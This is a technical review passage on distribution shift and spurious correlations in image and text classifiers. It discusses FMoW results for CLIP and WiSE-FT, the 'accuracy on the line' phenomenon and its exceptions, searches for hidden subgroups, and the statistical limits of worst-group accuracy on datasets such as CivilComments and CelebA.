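None of them beat ERM on any of these scores. The differences in worst-region accuracy are at most 2.3 points, with standard deviations of about 1 point. Chen and colleagues later tested three of the same methods and found that they had nearly identical worst-region accuracy: 33.6% for ERM, 33.5% for IRM and 33.0% for group DRO.

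Group DRO, CORAL and IRM were unlikely to improve accuracy on African images in particular. Koh and colleagues used years rather than regions as the domains, so group DRO gave extra weight to the years with the highest training loss. Grouping by region might not have helped either. On held-out images from the training period, accuracy was already among the highest for Africa, so group DRO could have given more weight to Europe or Asia instead. The hyperparameter search also selected the weakest penalties it tried for CORAL and IRM, as it did on most of the WILDS datasets.

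Koh and colleagues suggest using each image's date and coordinates, which these baselines ignore. Buildings and roads probably change gradually, so a model might follow the trend through time. It might also learn about a place with few images from other places with similar economies.

### CLIP and weight averaging

Much larger gains came from starting instead with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match each image with its text. CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means it classifies images without any training on the new task, by choosing the category whose description best fits each image.

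Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took a large CLIP network and fine-tuned it on labelled data. Fine-tuning tends to improve accuracy on images like the training data but can weaken CLIP's robustness to other images. Their method, WiSE-FT, therefore averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

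Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original CLIP model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when there is no other basis for choosing it. The averaged model is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned one.

| Model | ID average | OOD worst region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ERM (Koh and colleagues) | 59.7% | 32.3% | 27.4 points |
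| CLIP, zero-shot | 28.0% | 23.8% | 4.2 points |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 73.3% | 46.0% | 27.3 points |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT with $\alpha=0.5$ | 73.0% | 49.5% | 23.5 points |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT with the best $\alpha$ | 74.8% | 49.7% | 25.1 points |

Fine-tuned CLIP beat the DenseNet by 13.6 points on the earlier images and by 13.7 points in the worst region on the later ones, so the gap between CLIP's two scores was almost the same as the DenseNet's. Averaging the weights added 3.5 points in the worst region, with almost no loss on the earlier images. The best result from averaging, 49.7%, is close to the 48.6% that the much smaller DenseNet reached with newer training images.

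Wortsman and colleagues give no average for the later images, so the difference in the table combines the effects of time and region. That difference cannot show whether CLIP helped more on images from Africa than on images from other regions.

### Retraining the last layer

Chen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ERM model on extra data from outside the training distribution. Worst-region accuracy rose from 33.6% to 42.0%, and to 43.5% when they first trained the network with their own method for learning richer features.

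This gain of about 8 points is much smaller than the 22-point gain on CivilComments. Chen and colleagues conclude that ERM fails to learn all the useful features on FMoW, so a new final layer has fewer of them to use. Some of the gain may also come from training on newer images, since the extra data was probably the 2013–2016 validation set. Chen and colleagues report no average accuracy for these models.

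### Did the gap between regions shrink?

Li and colleagues chose a WiSE-FT version of CLIP that was about as accurate on the earlier images as three networks pretrained on ImageNet, then compared all four on the later images.

| Model | Earlier images | Later images | Later images from Africa | Gap between Africa and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with WiSE-FT | 61% | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
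| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 53% | 33% | 20 points |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 51% | 31% | 20 points |
| DPN-68, ERM | 61% | 53% | 31% | 22 points |

CLIP lost less accuracy over time than the other models. Accuracy in Africa improved somewhat more than average accuracy, but the gap between them was still only 2 points smaller than the DenseNet's 20-point gap. CLIP's mistakes in Africa were also less confident. Its average loss there was 3.08, compared with 5.41 for the DenseNet, although the two models had the same loss on the earlier images.

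Among the results that report both average and worst-region accuracy, training on recent labelled images helped Africa relative to other regions much more than a better starting model did. In the mixed-to-test comparison, the gap between the two scores on the later images was 8.8 points, against 20.7 points for the DenseNet trained only on older images.

Li and colleagues also asked whether someone could have chosen the best of the four models without seeing the later images. They calculated the average loss on the worst-off share $\alpha$ of the earlier images:

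$$W_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(Z)\,\big|\,\mu(Z)\ge q_{1-\alpha}\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the information attached to an image, such as its year, location, region and cloud cover, and in one version its true category. A second model estimates $\mu(Z)$, the expected loss for images with that information, and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the level that $\mu(Z)$ exceeds for a share $\alpha$ of the images. Unlike worst-region accuracy, this measure doesn't need a list of groups fixed in advance, and it can pick out, for example, cloudy images of African housing from one year.

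The DenseNet trained with IRM had the best average loss on the earlier images but was the least accurate of the four models on the later images. The new measure ranked CLIP first, by a margin that grew as $\alpha$ became smaller, and CLIP was the most accurate on the later images. The result is encouraging, but it rests on four models and one dataset, and only CLIP had a very different kind of pretraining.

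### Newer models

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined CLIP. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adapts the model to each new domain using a few images from that domain. It raised worst-region accuracy over VDPG, an earlier method of the same type, by 3.1 points with a smaller CLIP network but only 0.3 points with a larger one.

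In May 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reported that its method had the best worst-region accuracy among the fine-tuning methods it compared on that smaller network, and matched the best accuracy on earlier images. A simpler baseline, an L2 penalty, did equally well on FMoW. In its tests, WiSE-FT improved worst-region accuracy less than it improved accuracy on earlier images. Like Wortsman and colleagues, the paper reports only average accuracy for the earlier period and only worst-region accuracy for the later one, so its scores don't isolate the regional gap either.

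Pretraining on satellite images is not clearly better than pretraining on ordinary photographs. *Infra-Bench CLS* (September 2026) tested models on classifying infrastructure in satellite images from around the world, comparing several built for satellite data with DINOv3, a general vision model pretrained on ordinary images. After fine-tuning, DINOv3 scored highest, with a macro F1 of 0.579 and a weighted F1, which counts common categories more heavily, of 0.627. Most of the pretrained models also beat a smaller network trained end to end on the task once they were fine-tuned. The dataset is not FMoW, so these results are not direct evidence about Africa or change over time.

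### Possible overlap with pretraining data

CLIP was pretrained on web images and dates from 2021, while the FMoW collection dates from 2018, so CLIP may have already seen some of the test images. Its zero-shot accuracy of 28.0% on the earlier images is far above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 62 categories, but far too low for a model that had memorised the images together with their categories. CLIP could still have seen some of the images with unrelated captions or no captions, and become familiar with how they look.

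Indirect overlap between the pretraining data and the test period may matter more. The test is meant to measure how well a model trained only on past data performs on future data. A web collection from around 2020 probably includes many pictures of buildings, roads and towns from 2016–2018, even if it includes none of the test images. A model pretrained on it may therefore have learned what the test period looks like before fine-tuning begins. The same concern applies to models pretrained on satellite archives, which may include the places in the test set. ImageNet is older than the test images, so the DenseNet results are less affected by this problem, although the DenseNet is a much weaker model.

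FMoW cannot show how well current models will handle future images, because its images are older than most of the data those models were pretrained on. Testing how a 2026 model will do on next year's images would require labelled images newer than all of its pretraining data, including enough from Africa to score that region separately.

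## What out-of-distribution accuracy can and cannot show

On FMoW, fine-tuned CLIP beat the DenseNet by almost the same margin on the earlier images and in the worst region of the later ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on many datasets. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and one score often nearly determined the other. Other researchers have often taken this as evidence that spurious correlations seldom do harm in practice. They argue that if such correlations did harm, the models that exploited them best would have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy.

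### The straight line

For each dataset, Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same distribution and plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, with one point per model. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks.

They applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to each accuracy, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. A gain from 97% to 98% is about seven times as large on this scale as a gain from 50% to 51%. The transformed points lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

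| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A new test set that imitates the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new test set that imitates the original | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
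| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training longer, changing the settings or adding training data moved a model along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but not above it. The line lay below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal, so models still lost accuracy out of distribution, though by a predictable amount.

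A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of $d$ numbers from a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$, so the probit transform leaves only the fraction inside the brackets. Now let a shift multiply $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and add $\beta\Delta$ to the mean, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length 1. The new accuracy satisfies

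$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, ID accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99% correspond to OOD accuracies of about 72%, 88% and 95%. The second term moves a model off the line. If $\Delta$ is a random direction independent of the classifier, this term is of order $1/\sqrt d$ and almost vanishes when the input has many dimensions.

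A reversed spurious correlation is a different kind of shift because it changes the feature that the classifier relies on. In Colored MNIST, $\Delta$ would point against the colour feature, and the second term would be large and negative for every model that uses colour. The theorem therefore explains the line under the assumption that the shift is unrelated to what the models learned.

Some of the real shifts also broke the pattern. On Camelyon17, models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies between about 50% and 95%, and averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise of equal strength in every direction, $R^2$ was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as the simple model predicts.

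Miller and colleagues wrote that better in-distribution performance reliably improved out-of-distribution performance on shifts where the two followed a linear trend. They said it was unclear whether this was the only or best way to improve out-of-distribution performance.

### Models that gain on one score and lose on the other

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies could not have seen a trade-off because they compared too narrow a range of models. Their main experiment uses ten DenseNets that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. Teney's group retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

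They also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushes the copies to use different features:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of features that the frozen network computes from image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th copy of the last layer. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ shows which features that copy depends on, so the penalty is high when two copies depend on the same features.

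Within almost all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The decline was obvious among the diverse classifiers but hard to see among the ordinary ones, whose ID accuracies hardly differed. For some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so a model's accuracy on the new hospital could start to fall while its accuracy on the old ones was still rising.

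The decline disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracies and very different OOD accuracies. An earlier large study had reported the same shape and seen no trade-off on any dataset.

Because the penalty might create models that nobody would train in practice, Teney and colleagues also tested five more datasets with ordinary methods such as ERM and class balancing, measuring accuracy after every pass through the training data. Four of the five showed inverse patterns between ID and OOD accuracy to some extent. On Waterbirds and WildTime-arXiv (a dataset with a shift over time), the stopping point with the best ID accuracy was not the one with the best OOD accuracy. This is unsurprising on Waterbirds, because its designers weakened the link between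 bird and background in the test set, but WildTime-arXiv has no such deliberately added cue.

They relate the shape of the plot to the severity of the shift, though they call this ordering informal.

| OOD accuracy plotted against ID accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift, so the same features help on both |
| Vertical line, or no clear trend | The training data do not determine which of several useful features a model will use |
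| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead on the shifted data |
| Horizontal line at a low level | Severe shift, so almost nothing carries over |

A study that keeps only the models with the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy, as DomainBed's training-domain validation does, discards any model with better out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy but somewhat lower ID accuracy. The remaining models cover such a narrow range of ID accuracy that a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy cannot show up in the results.

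Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common trade-offs between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are. On Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge about the task exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their study, so the trade-off there is not a fixed limit.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute accuracy on the line, the strong correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, to the choice of test data. They argue that many benchmarks are misspecified because they contain no shift that would penalise reliance on a spurious feature. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears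 when these conditions hold.

A workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition. The link between the non-causal feature and the label must reverse in the shifted data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

Colored MNIST gives a simple version in symbols. Let $a$ be the accuracy of a rule that uses only the digit, which is the same everywhere, and let $c$ be the accuracy of a rule that uses only colour. A model that follows the digit on a fraction $q$ of the images where the two conflict, and colour on the rest, has accuracy

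$$\text{acc}=c+q\,(a-c)$$

Relying more on colour (a smaller $q$) therefore raises accuracy when $c>a$ and lowers it when $c<a$. The two scores move in opposite directions only if

$$c_{\text{ID}}>a>c_{\text{OOD}}$$

In the original dataset, where these three values are 85%, 75% and 10%, each point of ID accuracy gained through colour lowers OOD accuracy by $65/10=6.5$ points. If colour matched the label for 80% of the test images, OOD accuracy would be $80-5q$ percent. A model that used only colour would then score best on both, and a plot of many models would show OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy even though the link between colour and label had weakened.

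*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in tabular data. An earlier study of datasets about income, public health coverage and voting found that models with all the features generalised better than models with only the causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues point out that many of the non-causal features kept a stable link with the outcome across domains, while several features that the study had classified as causal did not.

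They illustrate the point with simulated data in which the outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the non-causal features and $s$ is 1 in training. With $s=1$ at test, a linear model that used everything did better than one that used only $x$. With $s=-1$ it did worse. Where the change happens follows from the formula if the features are independent and have variance 1. With noise of variance 1, the full model's expected squared error is $1+(1-s)^2\|\mathbf{b}\|^2$ and the causal model's is $1+s^2\|\mathbf{b}\|^2$, so the full model wins as long as $s$ is above one half. The non-causal link could lose almost half its strength before using it became a mistake.

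Two other studies support the argument that common benchmarks leave this case out. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that a single classifier does well in every domain of the prevailing benchmarks. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which each domain covers a different range of inputs, from correlation shift, in which the link between a cue and the label changes. It classifies PACS and VLCS, two image datasets in DomainBed, under diversity shift and Colored MNIST under correlation shift.

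Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most showed accuracy on the line, so they count only a few as suitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. The datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The same criterion, applied to the results of Miller and Teney, sorts the datasets as follows.

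| Dataset | ID and OOD accuracy across models | Suitable by this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with new test sets | Rise together | No |
| FMoW | Rise together | No |
| iWildCam | Rise together, less regularly without pretraining | No |
| Camelyon17 | No line, and a decline within most networks | Possibly |
| Waterbirds | Trade-off | Yes |
| WildTime-arXiv | Trade-off | Possibly |

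Plots of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy alone can show only that a benchmark possibly tests robustness to a spurious correlation. A shift that makes a spurious correlation harmful removes the linear trend between the two accuracies, but so do other changes, such as the random noise that Miller and colleagues added to CIFAR-10. Waterbirds does test this robustness, because its designers built the misleading cue into the dataset.

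A dataset that is "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious correlations can still serve other purposes. Models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies on FMoW lie almost perfectly on a line, yet the dataset still measures a large fall in accuracy over time, which matters to its users whatever the cause. The audit does weaken the inference that spurious correlations are harmless, because a dataset in which the cue remains useful cannot show what happens when the cue stops being useful.

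Such failures also occur outside benchmarks. Stanford HAI describes a medical dataset in which many X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could miss untreated patients. To find more tests of this kind, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the link between a cue and the outcome.

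### Searching the test set for a hidden reversal

OOD accuracy can also rise linearly with ID accuracy across models while the models with higher ID accuracy do worse on part of the OOD test set. A hypothetical test set might contain 700 ordinary photographs and 300 with a misleading cue. Model A is right on 70% of the ordinary photographs and 40% of those with the misleading cue. Model B, which has higher ID accuracy, is right on 85% and 20% respectively. B's overall accuracy is 65.5% and A's is 61%, so B looks more robust, although it is only half as accurate as A on the photographs with the misleading cue.

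Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for such parts without any group labels. They trained up to 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded in a table $Z$ whether model $i$ classified test example $j$ correctly ($Z_{ij}=1$) or not ($Z_{ij}=0$). The method gives each of the $n$ test examples a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and model $i$'s accuracy on the weighted examples is

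$$\text{acc}^{s}_i=\frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

It then looks for the weights that make the correlation between this accuracy and ID accuracy as low as possible, with both on the probit scale:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^n}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{s}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size $S$. Ideally each weight would be exactly 0 or 1, but fractional weights let the method improve the selection step by step, as in training a network. Repeating the search for different values of $S$ gives the largest subset on which the correlation is still about $-0.3$, the level at which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues start calling the relationship an inverse line.

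| Dataset | OOD test examples | Largest subset with an inverse line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

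On Terra Incognita, drawn from the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole test location and $-0.77$ on a subset of 1,000 photographs (about 16%). The excluded photographs tended to resemble the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones included hidden animals and infrared images. On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 overall and $-0.60$ on the 55,000 selected images.

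Because the method selects examples that produce an inverse correlation, it could pick, from thousands, those that the better models got wrong by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the subset with one set of models and measured the correlation with others, since chance mistakes by individual models would not carry over. The correlation was still inverse. It was weaker when the two sets contained different families of networks, such as ResNets in one and vision transformers in the other, but the conclusions did not change. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set alone does not produce the effect. Subsets of different sizes, each found in a separate search, also overlapped more than random ones would.

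These checks make it likely that the better models really are worse on the selected examples, but they leave more doubt about why. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also selected the examples that models most often got wrong, found a correlation near zero, and concluded that neither general difficulty nor wrong labels explains the effect. But if nearly all models fail on an example, their accuracies on it hardly differ, and the correlation will be near zero whatever made the example difficult.

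Wrong labels may still explain part of the effect. In a task with two labels, a model that recognises the true label 80% of the time scores 20% on mislabelled examples, and one that does so 90% of the time scores 10%, so the better model does worse without using any misleading cue. Results from vision-language models that had no training on the ID data count against this explanation. Those models showed positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17, whereas wrong labels should lower the scores of better models however they were trained. That comparison covered only images, so the question remains open for CivilComments, where annotators often disagree.

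Better models need not do worse on every image in the 77% of X-rays that together show an inverse line. A search for the largest possible subset combines images that have a strong reversal with many neutral ones until the correlation reaches the threshold. The correlation also does not measure the size of the loss in accuracy, since it can be strong when the accuracies differ by only a few points.

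The check used new models but the same examples, so it does not show which future X-rays will cause trouble. In the hospital records, patients with less common pleural conditions made up 68% of the selected X-rays by the published count, compared with 61% of the whole set. This difference identifies some of the affected patients but not the cue that misleads the models. The version of the paper in the NeurIPS proceedings states that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of mixing different kinds of examples, a weaker claim than the "is often" in an earlier version.

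### Wrong labels in the training data

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training label, including those flipped at random. They then tested the networks on images with correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when more were.

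A repeat of the experiment used more than 400 networks and FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite data with 30 categories and an added link between region and category.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rise together |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | Yes | Move in opposite directions |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | No | Rise together, less closely |

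The added link between region and category did not reverse the line alone, since the line held when the labels were correct. Label noise alone did not reverse it either, because networks trained with early stopping or strong weight penalties kept a positive relationship. The line reversed only when the network memorised the wrong labels. The experiment shows that the reversal can happen on photographs, but it gives little evidence of how often, because a noise level of 50% is extreme.

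Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Memorising a wrong label is possible only by using some of them, because the relevant features point to the right answer. On familiar data this costs little, but a shift in the nuisance features can then change the prediction. They prove a lower bound for linear classifiers. For an input that the classifier labels positive, the probability that the shift makes it negative is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, with

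$$\Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, and their weights have sizes between $\tau$ and $M$. The shift pushes these features against their weights by $\gamma$ on average, $\sigma$ limits the shift's random variation, and $C$ is the classifier's highest score on any input. The bound applies when $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma k$.

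Suppose all the weights are 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and $\sigma$ and $C$ are 1. The bound is 0 with 20 nuisance features, 71% with 40, and above 99.9% with 100. Together the features outweigh the signal, even though each has a small influence.

This theorem differs from that of Miller and colleagues mainly in the direction of the shift. Their shift has a random direction, which hardly affects any particular classifier, so the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy holds. In this theorem the shift points against the classifier's weights, and a classifier that uses more nuisance features loses more accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts in which only some components point against the weights, so the condition is less restrictive than it seems.

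More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model needs more nuisance features to memorise them all. In a simulated linear task, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when there was label noise. *Understanding Domain Generalization* uses a different analysis to reach a related conclusion, that label noise increases ERM's reliance on spurious correlations when the training set is finite.

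### What a higher OOD score supports

A higher OOD score is direct evidence that a model does better on average over the test distribution's mix of examples. A hospital that resembles the test hospital has good reason to prefer that model. On a dataset where OOD accuracy reliably rises linearly with ID accuracy across models, choosing the model with the best ID accuracy will usually also give the best OOD accuracy, and this requires no labelled data from the new domain.

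Higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy alone is weak evidence that a training method made a model more robust, because OOD accuracy often rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Suppose that ordinary models with 90% ID accuracy reach about 82% OOD, and those with 95% reach about 88%. A method that raises a model from the first pair of scores to the second has followed this trend, and a larger training set could have done the same. A method that reached 88% OOD with 90% ID accuracy would be 6 points above the trend, a difference that researchers call effective robustness. A comparison therefore needs ID scores and enough ordinary models to estimate the trend. Even then, pretraining on outside data could explain a score above it.

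Even a model above the line may rely on a spurious cue, if the cue still works in the test domains. *SpurBreast* (2025), a dataset of breast MRI scans, shows how an ordinary test can miss this. In two of its versions, either the scanner's magnetic field strength or the image's vertical alignment is correlated with the label in training. Networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation data that had the same correlation, but about 50% on test data. With weaker cues, such as the patient's menopausal status, test accuracy stayed above 70%.

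A low or unchanged OOD score is also ambiguous, because a harder test set or chance differences between runs can produce one. To claim that a model relies less on a particular cue, researchers need its accuracy on examples where the cue and the label disagree, which an average over the whole test set can hide.

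## What worst-group accuracy can and cannot show

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model does on examples where a misleading cue disagrees with the label, provided someone has identified the cue and labelled the test examples by it. Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that a model ignores the cue. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), for example, states that a good score on CivilComments implies that a model does not tend to use identity as a sign of toxicity. Its method, Fish, beat the best baseline by 4 points on the test set, and the paper concludes that Fish relied least on identity.

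A gain in worst-group accuracy is not enough to conclude that a model treats identities equally. Koh and colleagues got most of their gain over ERM on CivilComments by balancing toxic and non-toxic comments, and a model they trained this way still flagged harmless comments about some identities far more often than others.

### Cues that nobody has named

A model can do well on every named group and still depend on another cue. Suppose a hypothetical test set has 200 photographs each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The model ignores the background but uses fences to identify cows. A fence appears in 90% of the pictures in each cow group and 10% of the pictures in each camel group.

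| Photographs | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four named groups | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Cows with a fence | 360 | 342 | 95% |
| Cows without a fence | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Camels without a fence | 360 | 342 | 95% |
| Camels with a fence | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Worst-group accuracy is 88% if the groups combine animal and background, and 25% if they combine animal and fence. The unusual photographs make up only a tenth of each animal-background group, so getting all of them wrong would lower the first score by at most 10 points.

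Le and colleagues tested this on CelebA's hair-colour task. They trained models with group DRO and last-layer retraining (DFR) using gender labels only, then divided the test photographs by gender and by each of five other attributes. For each attribute, the table gives accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples.

| Attribute | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 48.5% | 88.7% | 86.1% |
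| No beard | 42.3% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Heavy makeup | 79.0% | 88.9% | 83.9% |
| Wearing lipstick | 79.1% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Young | 88.2% | 89.8% | 86.0% |
| Pale skin | 87.1% | 88.2% | 81.8% |

Both methods helped on beards, makeup and lipstick, probably because these attributes are closely linked to gender in the photographs. But DFR was 5.3 points less accurate than ERM on pale skin. Group DRO beat ERM on all six attributes, so training on one named cue does not necessarily harm groups defined by unnamed attributes.

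Finding the missing groups automatically is difficult. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether SpRAy could recover cues they already knew about. SpRAy makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the network, then clusters images with similar heatmaps. On Camelyon17 it instead picked out a black bar on a few slides, which appeared only on healthy tissue in their sample. On CelebA the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the black bar or the background colour, so they could not measure accuracy on those groups.

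Once researchers find such a cue, they can use it to define more groups, and the search for hidden subsets described in the previous section needs no group labels. But each added cue splits the test set into smaller groups, which makes the accuracy estimate for each group less certain.

### Small groups and the lowest of many scores

The CivilComments test set has only 520 toxic comments that mention other religions, and ERM classified 57.4% of them correctly. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ examples is

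$$s=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 2.2 points here, so a 95% interval runs from about 53% to 62%. Training the model more times does not narrow the interval, because every run is tested on the same 520 comments. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. Koh and colleagues found that scores on shifted data varied between runs only slightly more than in-distribution scores on most WILDS datasets, with average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points respectively. They left CivilComments and Amazon out of these averages because scores on those datasets are computed on smaller subpopulations and so vary more.

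Taking the minimum also pushes the score down. Suppose $k$ independent groups have the same true accuracy $a$ and the same standard error $s$. Some will score below $a$ by chance, and worst-group accuracy keeps only the lowest. On average it will be

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest score}]\approx a-c_k\,s$$

where $c_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is about 1.03 for 4 groups, 1.77 for 16 and 2.39 for 72. With a standard error of 2 points, the score would be too low by about 2.1, 3.5 and 4.8 points respectively. Dividing the same comments into more groups therefore tends to lower the score by chance alone.

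The effect on CivilComments is smaller than 3.5 points. The 16 groups overlap, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes, so several scores tend to rise or fall together by chance. Most groups are also much larger than 520 comments. The standard error of accuracy on the 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women is about a quarter of a point.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. If one group's accuracy is far below the others, chance rarely changes which group is lowest, and the score is about right. Koh and colleagues published results by group for a group DRO model, and four of its 16 accuracies lie between 69.2% and 72.2%, so chance has more influence on which is lowest. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the benefit of methods that make the groups' accuracies more equal.

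Comparisons between models on the same comments are more reliable than the scores themselves, because a difficult sample lowers both models' accuracy. Suppose two models are equally accurate in general, but on 52 of the 520 comments one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then $\sqrt{52}/520$, or 1.4 points. It would be about 3.1 points if each model had its own sample of 520 comments.

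Some researchers leave out the smallest groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a 20,000-comment test sample from the original CivilComments data and excludes groups with fewer than 50 examples, such as comments that mention Hindus or atheists. It also counts each comment only under the first identity it mentions, so the groups don't overlap. The group of comments that mention Jewish people remains, but it has only 83 examples, so an accuracy of 80% would still have a 95% interval of almost 9 points either way. Excluding small groups makes the score steadier, but failures on comments that mention Hindus or atheists no longer affect it.

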